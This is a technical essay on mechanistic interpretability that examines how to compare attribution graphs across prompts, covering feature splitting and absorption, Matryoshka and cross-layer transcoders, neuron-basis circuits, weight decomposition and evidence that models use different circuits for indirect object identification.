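The order of the features gives a natural way to compare graphs. A researcher could match the early features first, to find the outline that all the prompts share, and then use later ones to describe how the prompts differ. Suppose a Matryoshka transcoder produced these nodes for three questions about state capitals (the features are invented):

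| Part of the dictionary | Dallas | Houston | Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prefix | US city, US state, say a capital | US city, US state, say a capital | US city, US state, say a capital |
| Added by the second prefix | Texas, say Austin | Texas, say Austin | California, say Sacramento |
| Remaining features | Dallas, Texas sport | Houston, Texas law | Oakland, California coast |

The first row gives the common outline, from city to state to capital. The second row contains the part that should change with the state, and the third contains details that may not matter to the answer. If you ignore these levels and match features by index, the Jaccard overlap is 5/9 (0.56) between Dallas and Houston but 3/11 (0.27) between Dallas and Oakland, which suggests that the model does something rather different for Oakland.

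The outline alone doesn't describe a mechanism. A "US state" feature would fire on almost any sentence about a state, so finding it in all three graphs is weak evidence that they work the same way. The feature is also the same for Texas and California, so the information about which capital comes next has to come from the second row. To describe the mechanism across prompts, a researcher would still need to show that "Texas" affects "say Austin" the same way "California" affects "say Sacramento".

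Concepts also don't always form a tree. Bussmann and colleagues drew trees linking features in small dictionaries to narrower ones in larger dictionaries, and some features had several parents. To keep the drawings simple, they showed only the closest parent. A "Digital" feature, for example, could come under both "starts with D" and "electronics". A Matryoshka dictionary can represent this because it orders features without assigning each one a single parent, so both general features could fire with "Digital". A matching rule that replaces each specific feature with its parent would have to choose between them, and the right choice depends on the prompt. Comparing the early features directly avoids that choice.

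Some concepts, such as colour and shape, can't be ranked by generality. A large dictionary can still combine them in one feature for "blue square", so that one feature activates instead of separate ones for "blue" and "square". This is called composition, and it makes features overlap. Matryoshka training reduces that overlap but doesn't remove it.

For concepts that vary continuously, such as the number of characters in a line, an early prefix might divide the range into a few wide intervals. Two prompts with values on opposite sides of a boundary would still activate different features.

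### Breaking features into parts

Leask and colleagues instead start with an existing dictionary and train a meta-SAE, which represents each feature's decoder vector as a combination of a few meta-features. They trained one with 2,304 meta-features on a GPT-2 small dictionary of 49,152 features, and it uses an average of four meta-features per feature. The "Einstein" feature, for example, combines meta-features that include ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, and words starting with a capital E.

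The last of these parts is what absorption would produce. If the "Einstein" feature has taken over the work of a general letter feature, its decoder contains the letter's direction, and a meta-SAE can bring it to light. This could solve a problem with grouping, where adding "short" to the "starts with S" family would also add everything else that "short" does. Write the decoder of feature $i$ as

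$$d_i=\sum_k m_{ik}u_k+r_i,$$

where $u_k$ is the direction of meta-feature $k$, $m_{ik}$ its amount in feature $i$, and $r_i$ the remainder. The edges in an attribution graph are linear in the decoder, so each edge divides into the same parts. In the earlier example, the "short" feature has an edge of 5 to a feature that promotes the letter S. If 4 of this comes from the "starts with S" direction and 1 from everything else, the graphs for "Sam" and "short" both contain a contribution of 4 from the same direction. The shared step reappears without any need to treat the two features as one.

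Nobody appears to have tried this on attribution graphs, and the remainder could be large, because the GPT-2 meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The parts it found were reasonably meaningful. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Bussmann and colleagues' meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance for a Matryoshka dictionary and 55% for an ordinary one, which suggests that the Matryoshka features have less in common with one another.

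Leask and colleagues also found that the meta-features closely resembled those of an ordinary 3,072-feature dictionary. So small dictionaries are incomplete, while large ones contain features that break down into features from small ones. The team concludes that no dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible units, and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task. The evidence comes from two small models. A meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary itself, so the same incentives affect its training, and its features may not be indivisible either.

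If no single level of detail is correct, two researchers could both be right when one counts a shared "state" step and the other counts a separate step for each state. They should report the level at which they compare the graphs and check whether their conclusion changes at another level.

### What cross-layer transcoders merge and what they hide

Many attribution graphs use CLTs, which already merge one kind of duplicate, the chains of similar features that per-layer transcoders produce in successive layers. In Ameisen and colleagues' example about Zagreb and Copenhagen, the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths leave fewer nodes to match between prompts.

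However, this merging works across layers, not across contexts. The features in the "during" experiment came from CLTs and still split. The CLT's training objective does not favour one feature for both legal text and news over a separate feature for each.

CLTs can also merge too much. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a hand-built network with four inputs and two layers. The first layer computes whether the inputs in each of two pairs differ, and the second layer combines the two results. The paper reports that a CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. The per-layer transcoders kept both steps.

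The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of all of a feature's decoder vectors. Once an early feature is active, writing to another layer adds relatively little to the penalty. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, whereas two separate features that each write one of these vectors have a total length of 2. The result is like absorption across layers, because an early feature produces output that a later one would otherwise produce.

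The same shortcut seems to appear in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In CLT graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the contribution to the answer came from features in the first two layers.

The MIT software licence is an especially relevant example for comparing prompts. Gemma-2-2B can recite the licence, including the word "sell" at the end of a list of verbs. The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph,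 which made the sentence look purely memorised. If the per-layer graph is right, the CLT left out the step that the licence shares with other text.

It's not certain which graph is right, because nobody knows the model's true computation. Per-layer transcoders can go wrong too. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread constructs simple cases, starting with the absolute-value function, in which a transcoder computes the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's.

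One suggestion, from the work that gave the licence example, is to add up the decoder lengths for each layer separately, so that the penalty for writing to two layers is 2 instead of 1.41. This was untested when proposed, but someone who tried a similar penalty on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would block the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

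### The missing test on attribution graphs

Matryoshka training carries over easily to transcoders. The target becomes the MLP layer's output, and each prefix has to predict it without later features. Such dictionaries now exist. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection also includes CLTs for the two smallest models. Google DeepMind (2025) lists Matryoshka training among the techniques behind the release.

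The team also used the prefixes to build its multi-layer dictionaries. It took early features from each layer's dictionary, except any that closely matched one already taken from an earlier layer, and then trained the combined set further. This again removes duplicates between layers, not between contexts.

Neuronpedia announced support for drawing attribution graphs with these transcoders on its demonstration page, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar applied the CLTs to a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model to detect where it departs from the original, but this compares models rather than prompts. No published study appears to have drawn graphs with a hierarchical transcoder for many prompts and checked whether the early features recur more often. The gains from Matryoshka training are well established for sparse autoencoders on first-letter tasks, but its benefit for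 matching graphs is still a prediction.

The "during" experiment would be a good test of that prediction. Someone could train an ordinary and a Matryoshka transcoder on the same model, with the same data, number of features and average number of active features. They would then collect a few hundred prompts, drawn from many kinds of text, that the model completes with "during", and a control set that it completes with other words. For each feature, they would record the share of prompts in each set on which it fires. The controls are necessary because a feature that fires on everything would also appear in every "during" graph.

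The share is more informative than a test of whether a feature fires on every prompt, because even a fairly general feature can fail that test. Repeating the comparison at several dictionary sizes would also show whether the best "during" feature stays general as the Matryoshka dictionary grows.

The researcher would also need to ablate the best feature on each prompt. A general "say during" feature might fire on every prompt while narrower features account for most of the answer. Matching would then look better even though the matched feature explained little.

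If a general feature recurred across prompts in the Matryoshka dictionary, ablating it lowered the probability of "during", and the ordinary dictionary had no equivalent, the ordinary dictionary would have split a shared step. If no such feature appeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might reach "during" in several ways, or the general feature might have landed in the same part of the dictionary as its variants, where Matryoshka training does not protect it.

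## The case for using neurons instead of learned features

Grouping features and training hierarchical dictionaries are both ways to repair a dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. The paper points out that learned features come with splitting, absorption and error terms. Neurons need no dictionary training, and neuron $i$ has the same weights on every prompt.

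Researchers had mostly avoided neurons, partly because of superposition and partly because circuits made of neurons seemed far too large. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found that in Pythia-70M, a small research model, about 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance on a grammar task, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Arora and colleagues think such comparisons have usually put neurons at a disadvantage, and they make two changes.

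### Activations before the down-projection

The first change is in which numbers count as neurons. In most current models, neuron $i$ of an MLP layer computes

$$a_i = s(g_i)\,g_i\,u_i,\qquad g_i = W_{gate}^{(i)}x,\qquad u_i = W_{up}^{(i)}x,$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $s$ rises smoothly from about 0 to 1. The down-projection $W_{down}$ then turns the activations $a$ into the layer's output.

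Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of them, and a single active neuron generally writes to all of them, so its effect looks like thousands of small ones. Arora and colleagues instead use the 14,336 neuron activations $a_i$. The nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which encourages the model's computation to align with individual neurons during training. Nothing comparable encourages alignment with the output coordinates.

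### Scoring neurons with RelP

The second change is in how to score a neuron's importance. The most direct way is to replace its activation with the value from a contrasting prompt, rerun the model and see how the answer changes. That is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers estimate the effect from a gradient:

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

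Here $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are the neuron's activations on the prompt and the contrasting prompt, and $m$ measures the answer. The gradient at a single point can be misleading in a deep network. The usual remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several values between $v(x')$ and $v(x)$. Each value needs its own backward pass.

RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass because it takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. The copy freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, as attribution graphs do, and also freezes $s(g_i)$ inside each neuron.

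The rest of the neuron is a product of two terms, $g$ and $u$, that both depend on the input, so a plain gradient would count it twice. Suppose $s=1$, $g=2$ and $u=3$, so the activation is 6. The input gets credit for 6 through $g$ and 6 through $u$. RelP halves both, which restores the total to 6. Without the halving, a path through three MLP layers would be counted eight times.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts to compare both kinds of estimate with the results of actually replacing activations. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the plain gradient. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

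### How small the circuits get

Arora and colleagues tested both changes on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should prefer "have" to "has". They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences per pattern to choose a circuit and 40 to test it. To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and computed

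$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb form, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit averaged out. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. They also averaged out the circuit and kept the rest, which should bring the score close to 0.

On Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, even with integrated gradients. RelP then closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoder features. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Neurons were also competitive with learned features on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

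The 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M also came from RelP, so the scoring method can't be why that number was so much higher. Much of the difference is probably due to the choice of output coordinates, though the models also differ.

These experiments compare neurons with sparse autoencoders, but attribution graphs mostly use transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, with mixed results. It uses the replacement score, which is the share of influence from prompt to answer that runs through a graph's units rather than its error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features did not. So neurons avoid error terms only if a graph keeps every neuron. Pruning the weaker ones leaves their combined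 effect out of the graph, much like whatever a dictionary fails to capture.

But when Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLP layers with only their strongest neurons plus a trained linear correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, even though the layer outputs were less accurate. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

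### What a fixed basis changes for matching

Absorption can keep a "starts with S" feature from firing on "short", because the sparsity objective used to learn features can move a concept from one feature to another between contexts. Neurons aren't learned with that objective, so they avoid this problem. If a neuron fires on "Sam" but not on "short", the model itself processes the two words differently at that point. The number of neurons is also fixed, so a researcher can't change how much two graphs share by training a larger dictionary.

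Different neurons can still implement the same mechanism, because training may have given several neurons the same function in different contexts. But a researcher can study how the function is divided among those neurons as a fact about the model.

Arora and colleagues have some direct evidence that neurons keep their roles. They traced 50 questions about state capitals in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and picked out neuron 8079 in layer 23, which fires on "is" in sentences about state capitals. Changing only this neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state (e.g. "Austin" to "Texas") on a majority of the questions. No feature in the "during" experiment was that consistent. But the 50 questions share a template, so a context-specific neuron could have produced the same result. A fair comparison would test neurons and features on the same varied prompts.

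For the Dallas question alone, the team traced 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the word "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states. The groups match those in the Claude graph, but the team already knew that graph when they chose the 23 neurons by hand, so the match is less convincing than the steering results.

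### When one neuron has several roles

With neurons, there is more risk of making two mechanisms look like one, because the same neuron may do different things on two prompts.

Researchers can easily fix part of this by treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do. The two signs often occur on largely unrelated text. For example, neuron 11158 in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

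That doesn't help when one sign covers several concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski had Gemma 3 4B translate the Russian word for "red", they found three relevant neurons in layer 22, none of them specific to "red". One fires on "red" and "transparent", one on colours in general, and one on similar-sounding strings such as "ted" and "teddy". Suppose another prompt, about clear glass, activates the first of these neurons and two others. The two prompts would share one neuron out of five, an overlap of 0.2. That is higher than the 0.11 typical of two graphs with the same algorithm in the earlier calculation with five-way splitting.

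Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts were those on which the units fired most strongly, but clearly worse when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations. A match between two graphs is therefore more reliable if the neuron fires strongly in both.

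Individual neurons also don't correspond to very specific concepts. For 1,500 common phrases such as "social security", the researchers looked for the best detector in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0% for the best neuron. The figure was much lower for two dictionaries for Qwen 3 4B, at 2.6% for an ordinary transcoder and 21.7% for a Matryoshka one.

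A fixed basis doesn't remove the problem of features along a curve either, because neurons, like features, can divide a continuous variable into stretches. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for character-count features in Gemma 3 4B and found eight clear ones in layer 20. Seven of them closely matched a single neuron's response to position in the line.

### Neurons still need grouping

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is too large for a person to read and that neurons need to be clustered, so they built ADAG. Patel and colleagues tested whether neurons are as easy to group as features. They ran their annotation pipeline on neurons in Gemma-2-2B, using the same 100 questions about capitals. To keep the comparison fair, they matched the text that the descriptions came from and described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

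| Per graph, on average | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the graph | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Units placed in a supernode | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share placed in a supernode | 21.6% | 60.2% |

The team had to keep about three times as many neurons as features to end up with a similar number in supernodes. On a question about Burlington, the neuron graph still lacked the supernode for Vermont that the transcoder graph had. On a question about Wilmington, it lacked supernodes for Philadelphia and New Jersey. The loss of Vermont is more serious, because Philadelphia and New Jersey are near Wilmington but aren't steps on the way from Delaware to Dover.

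Because the pipeline relies on descriptions, its results depend partly on how easy a unit is to describe. A neuron that represents Vermont and three unrelated concepts may get a vague description and stay ungrouped, even if it affects the answer. ADAG, which doesn't group neurons by description, did find clusters for individual states in the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

### Transcoder features that follow single neurons

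The choice between neurons and learned features may matter less than it seems, at least in later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features are close copies of neurons. At high activation, a neuron responds mainly to one direction in the input, $W_{up}^{(i)}+W_{gate}^{(i)}$ for its positive sign or $W_{up}^{(i)}-W_{gate}^{(i)}$ for its negative sign, and it writes along column $i$ of $W_{down}$. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a high cosine similarity to these directions for the same neuron. The table uses a threshold of 0.7 and compares the first and second halves of each model:

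| Transcoder for | Share of dictionary, early → late | Share of active features, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.6% → 7.2% | 22% → 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9% → 17.7% | 22% → 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% → 31.1% | 24% → 34% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% → 3.8% | 26% → 14% |

Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary but fire far more often than other features. In the attribution graphs studied, using a threshold of 0.6, they made up about 40% or more of the nodes in the last third of the layers, but at most a third in the earliest layers.

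Neuron features also seem to split much less. In the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, most matched neurons had only a few neuron features, with a median of two, typically one for each sign. In a series of dictionaries trained on that layer, increasing the size from about 32,000 to a million features raised the number of neuron features only from 8,100 to 11,500.

Some neurons are exceptions. Neuron 8952 in layer 21 has two well-aligned features for the same sign, which respond to slightly different positions in a line of text. Neuron 4858 in layer 20 has one well-aligned feature for its positive sign and another that follows the neuron's response to line position but is well below the weight threshold.

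The second exception points to a weakness in the measure, which counts a split variant only if it stays close to the neuron. If a variant combines the neuron's direction with a context-specific direction at right angles to it, its similarity to the neuron drops below 0.7 once the context-specific part is about as long as the neuron part. Neuron features also fire only about a third as often as their neurons, so other features may cover the remaining contexts. The count shows only that dictionaries rarely contain several close copies of a neuron, not that they rarely split what the neuron does.

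### What to make of the other features

Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that many of the remaining features are partly arbitrary. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and looked for features with a close match in the other run. In the smallest dictionaries, 9,800 features had a close match, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. They also compared how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in the input. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but about 0.05 for the other features.

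Two graphs that share their neuron features but differ in their other features are weak evidence of two mechanisms, because some of the differing nodes might not have existed if the dictionary had started from other random weights. Researchers could check this by retraining the dictionary with a new random seed and comparing the graphs again.

Discarding every feature that doesn't resemble a neuron would be a mistake, though. The dictionaries in that test kept a fixed number of features active, but a dictionary of 262,000 features that used JumpReLU, as Gemma Scope does, had about 67,000 that recurred in a second run and only 13,000 neuron features. At least four fifths of its stable features were something else, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what they are. Some learned features also separate concepts that neurons mix. In the "red" example, one of their transcoders had features that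 fired most strongly only on "red" and whose decoders were roughly weighted sums of four neurons' output directions.

Their arithmetic experiment is another reason for caution. Earlier work had traced much of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In a transcoder for that layer, the researchers found 87 features that write to the same part of the output. Removing the 63 that closely match those neurons cut accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers consider them artefacts of training. But removing all 87 cut accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 apparently matter once the others are gone. Ablating only one group of features can therefore miss that group's contribution.

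### Decomposing the weights

Another way to avoid learned features is to divide up the model's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^\top,$$

where piece $c$ reads the direction $V_c$ and writes the direction $U_c$. Training looks for pieces such that each input needs only a few, and such that removing any combination of the others barely changes the model's output. The method searches for the most harmful removals and trains against them.

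This should discourage splitting. A dictionary can hold one copy of a mechanism for "Lake" and another for "lake", because each copy's encoder can keep that copy inactive on the other word. If the weights held two such copies, both would usually respond to "Lake". Leaving the second copy in would then double the output, so it couldn't count as unneeded.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and reported less splitting than in per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. The method also covers attention layers, which transcoders leave out. Bushnaq and colleagues expect explanations of single inputs to combine into more general ones, because the pieces hold up under many different removals. One could test this by counting how often the same piece recurs with the same effect across varied prompts that share an answer, as in the "during"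 experiment.

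## The case that different prompts run different mechanisms

A model may solve the same kind of problem in different ways on different prompts. If so, forcing the graphs to agree, whether by grouping features, training hierarchical dictionaries or switching to neurons, would hide a real result. The strongest evidence for this comes from attention heads, which are part of the model itself, so neither feature splitting nor absorption can explain why their behaviour varies.

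### Circuits for choosing between two names

The evidence concerns indirect object identification, a standard task in circuit research. After "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", a model should answer "Kelly". If A is the answer and B the repeated name, this sentence has the order BABA. "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" has the order ABBA, because the answer, "Justin", comes first. A person could use the same rule for both, choosing the name that appears only once.

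Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each of 3,000 such prompts. The set covered 15 wordings in both name orders, with 100 prompts for each combination. They ran the prompts on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

Their method, ACC++, finds what causes a head to attend from one token to another. Before normalisation, a head's attention score from token $d$ to token $s$ is

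$$x_d^\top\Omega\,x_s=\sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s),$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the two tokens' vectors and $\Omega$ is a matrix that depends only on the head's weights. The right-hand side is a singular value decomposition, which divides the matrix into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$. A term is large when one token's vector contains the first direction of a pair and the other token's vector contains the second.

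Each token's vector is a sum of what earlier heads and MLP layers added to it, so ACC++ can calculate how much each earlier component contributes along each direction. It calls each contribution a signal. It ranks the signals by their effect on the head's attention, then removes them, starting with the largest effect, until the attention weight falls below 2.5 times an even share. With 20 tokens to attend to, an even share is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.125. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit. ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards, using a single run of the model and no learned features.

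### How the prompts fall into families

Franco and colleagues compared the circuits at three levels of detail: their components, their connections, and the signals that pass along each connection. They measured the distance between two circuits as one minus their Jaccard overlap, then repeatedly joined the closest groups of circuits.

No model had a single circuit for the task. GPT-2's circuits grouped mainly by name order, and Pythia's mainly by wording. Gemma's groups were much less distinct. The groups were clearest in the signals and least clear in the components, so circuits in different groups often use the same heads but pass different information between those heads.

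The distances show how loose these families are. The table gives the average distance between circuits for prompts of the same kind, relative to the average for all prompts in that model:

| Prompts share | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name order | 0.96–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Wording | 0.85–0.99 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.94–0.99 |

In GPT-2, the circuits for two prompts with the same name order are only 2% to 4% closer than average. This may understate the difference, because distances change little when overlaps are low. If the average overlap were 0.10, a distance 3% below average would mean an overlap of about 0.13, roughly a quarter higher. Even so, most of the variation is among prompts with the same name order. For Gemma, Franco and colleagues conclude that the circuits depend on finer details of the prompt than name order or wording.

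To represent a family, they propose the circuit with the smallest total distance to all the others in it:

$$\hat{c}=\arg\min_{c}\sum_i d(c_i,c).$$

This is always the circuit of an actual prompt, so unlike a merged circuit it can't combine parts that never occur together. But it may describe a loose family poorly.

### Two ways to find the right name

GPT-2's representative circuits for the two name orders, ABBA and BABA, are similar in some parts and different in others. Head 9 in layer 5 receives nearly the same signals in both. Head 2 in layer 3 of the BABA circuit receives much the same information as head 7 in layer 4 of the ABBA circuit, so different heads can fill the same role. Matching heads by number would miss this correspondence, just as matching features by number misses split variants.

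The most important difference is at head 9 in layer 9, which copies the chosen name to the end of the sentence. This head appears in both circuits, but its input signals in the two circuits point in partly opposite directions. Franco and colleagues gave a language model text that strongly produced these signals and had it describe them. On the Jack and Kelly prompt, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the copying head responds to the match.

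That can't work for "Justin", which comes first in its pair. The signals in the ABBA circuit instead concern more general structure, such as a token that completes a sequence or mirrors an earlier element. GPT-2 therefore seems to find the answer in at least two ways, depending on where the answer appears.

This explanation is more convincing than the clusters alone because it gives a reason for the difference. But it relies on automatic descriptions, and only 63% of GPT-2's signals had descriptions that fit their strongest examples reliably better than they fit random text. Franco and colleagues also didn't test whether the circuits could replace each other.

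In Pythia, the circuits for "working at the" and "commuting to the" fall into different clusters, yet most of the closely matching signals go to the same heads and differ only in the words involved, so the two circuits may largely be the same mechanism. In another experiment, with four languages, the models reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language and were more alike in related languages.

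### Many circuits for the same prompts

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) claim more broadly that a model has many distinct mechanisms for one task. They searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could identify the right name when every other connection was set to zero. After finding one such circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

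The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total. Both produced the right name on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Eight other tasks gave similar pairs, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

Both circuits work on the same prompts, so the result doesn't show that the model changes its mechanism from prompt to prompt. It's also doubtful that they are separate mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, one would expect it to keep working. Either it depends on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

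The paper's own theory is also consistent with a single computation that can be described in many ways. It treats the answer as a sum of many small contributions, so different subsets can give nearly the same total. Suppose twelve connections each add 1 to the right name's lead, and a lead of 3 is enough. Any three connections then form a working circuit. There are 220 such circuits, and as many as four can have no connections in common, but the model always adds up all twelve connections.

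Chen and colleagues prefer to describe the circuits as competing mechanisms that are all active in normal operation. Their experiments establish a weaker claim, that many small subsets are sufficient. They also ran ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time, and changed only the order in which it examined the heads within a layer between runs. Only 174 of the 608 connections found across the runs appeared every time. The search order can't affect how the model works, so all of that variation came from the method.

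The searches agreed more than the low overlaps suggest. Eleven connections appeared in all 20 searches with the penalty. If each search had chosen its connections at random, almost certainly none would have. These 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy, and a chain of three gave 86.7%. The full model could compensate for the removal of any one link in that chain with almost no loss of accuracy, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%.

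When the search couldn't use the three-link chain, it found no circuit that worked well on both name orders, but it found good circuits for each order separately. This fits the two families that Franco and colleagues found, but we would also expect it if more subsets of connections are sufficient for a narrower task.

ACC++ traces the signals that drive attention in an intact run, which makes it better evidence about what the model normally does. But it removes signals greedily, so a small change in the prompt could change which of two nearly equal signals it removes. Different structure alone isn't enough to establish different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that structurally different circuits for common and rare words worked on each other's prompts.

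### A shared core of features

Evidence from learned features is more mixed. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, the study that found a recurring core and a varying remainder, builds attribution graphs that explain a probe's score instead of the next token. The score measures how strongly the model represents a concept, such as toxicity. Across 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the score recurred 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

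That multiple doesn't show how common the core features are. If a random feature appeared in 2% of graphs, a feature that appeared six times as often would still be in only 12%. The selection method also affects the result, because it favours features that recur. The paper regressed the score on whether each feature was present in each prompt's graph, and a feature in only two graphs can explain little of the variation in the score. The regression also can't select a feature that is present in every graph, because it doesn't help predict differences between prompts.

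Some individual features were common. The most informative one for sentiment appeared in 87 of the 100 graphs, but it fired about equally on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects the type of text. For toxicity, one important feature fired on insults about someone's intelligence and appeared in about half the graphs. Another fired on strong swear words and slurs.

These two could be split variants of a general feature for toxic language, or the model could process the two kinds of language differently. The paper reports no check to distinguish these possibilities, either for the core features or for the ones that vary. It mentions that the dictionary may merge or omit features, but not that it may split them. It cites Chen and colleagues and describes its result as a replication, but their circuits varied on the same prompts, while the paper's graphs vary across prompts.

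The paper shows more clearly that different features affect the probe's score and the next token. For each prompt, it compared the graph for the probe's score with the graph for the next token. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut Gemma-2-2B's average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Removing those found only in the next-token graph changed the next token on every prompt and barely affected the score. A similar test on features that vary from prompt to prompt would be much more informative than their recurrence rates.

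### Nodes that change when one word is added

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, made much smaller changes to prompts, adding a single word such as "please", "banana" or an insult to the end of questions from three standard benchmarks. They drew attribution graphs for three small open models, including Gemma-2-2B, and measured how much each feature's activation varied across the versions of a question. They called the quarter of nodes that varied least "core" and the quarter that varied most "variant".

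On elementary science questions, adding strongly toxic words raised the average activation of variant nodes by 163% and their influence on the answer by 70%. The activation of core nodes fell by 39% and their influence by 24%. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added words may redirect computation away from stable reasoning. The percentage increases are large partly because variant nodes started from a low level, and the rise in their activation was only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

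The definition of the groups also guarantees that variant nodes change more in activation. Influence is a fairer comparison because it was not used to define the groups, and the differences in influence are small. Averaged over the three benchmarks, influence changed by 40% for core nodes, 45% for random nodes and 49% for variant nodes. On one benchmark, it changed less for variant nodes than for core nodes.

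Feature splitting could put a stable step in the variant group. Suppose five features represent the same step, with exactly one active on each prompt. Each has activation 1 on a fifth of the prompts and 0 on the rest, so its variance is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$, although the five activations always sum to 1. A single general feature for the step would have zero variance and count as core.

Shimgekar and colleagues don't report checking for this, and their examples contain some likely duplicates. In Llama 3.2 1B, the most active feature for polite words was number 5703 in layer 14 on two questions and number 85491 in layer 15 on a third. The top three trigger words for both are "please", "pls" and "kindly". The two features could be copies that a cross-layer transcoder would merge, or they could have different effects later on.

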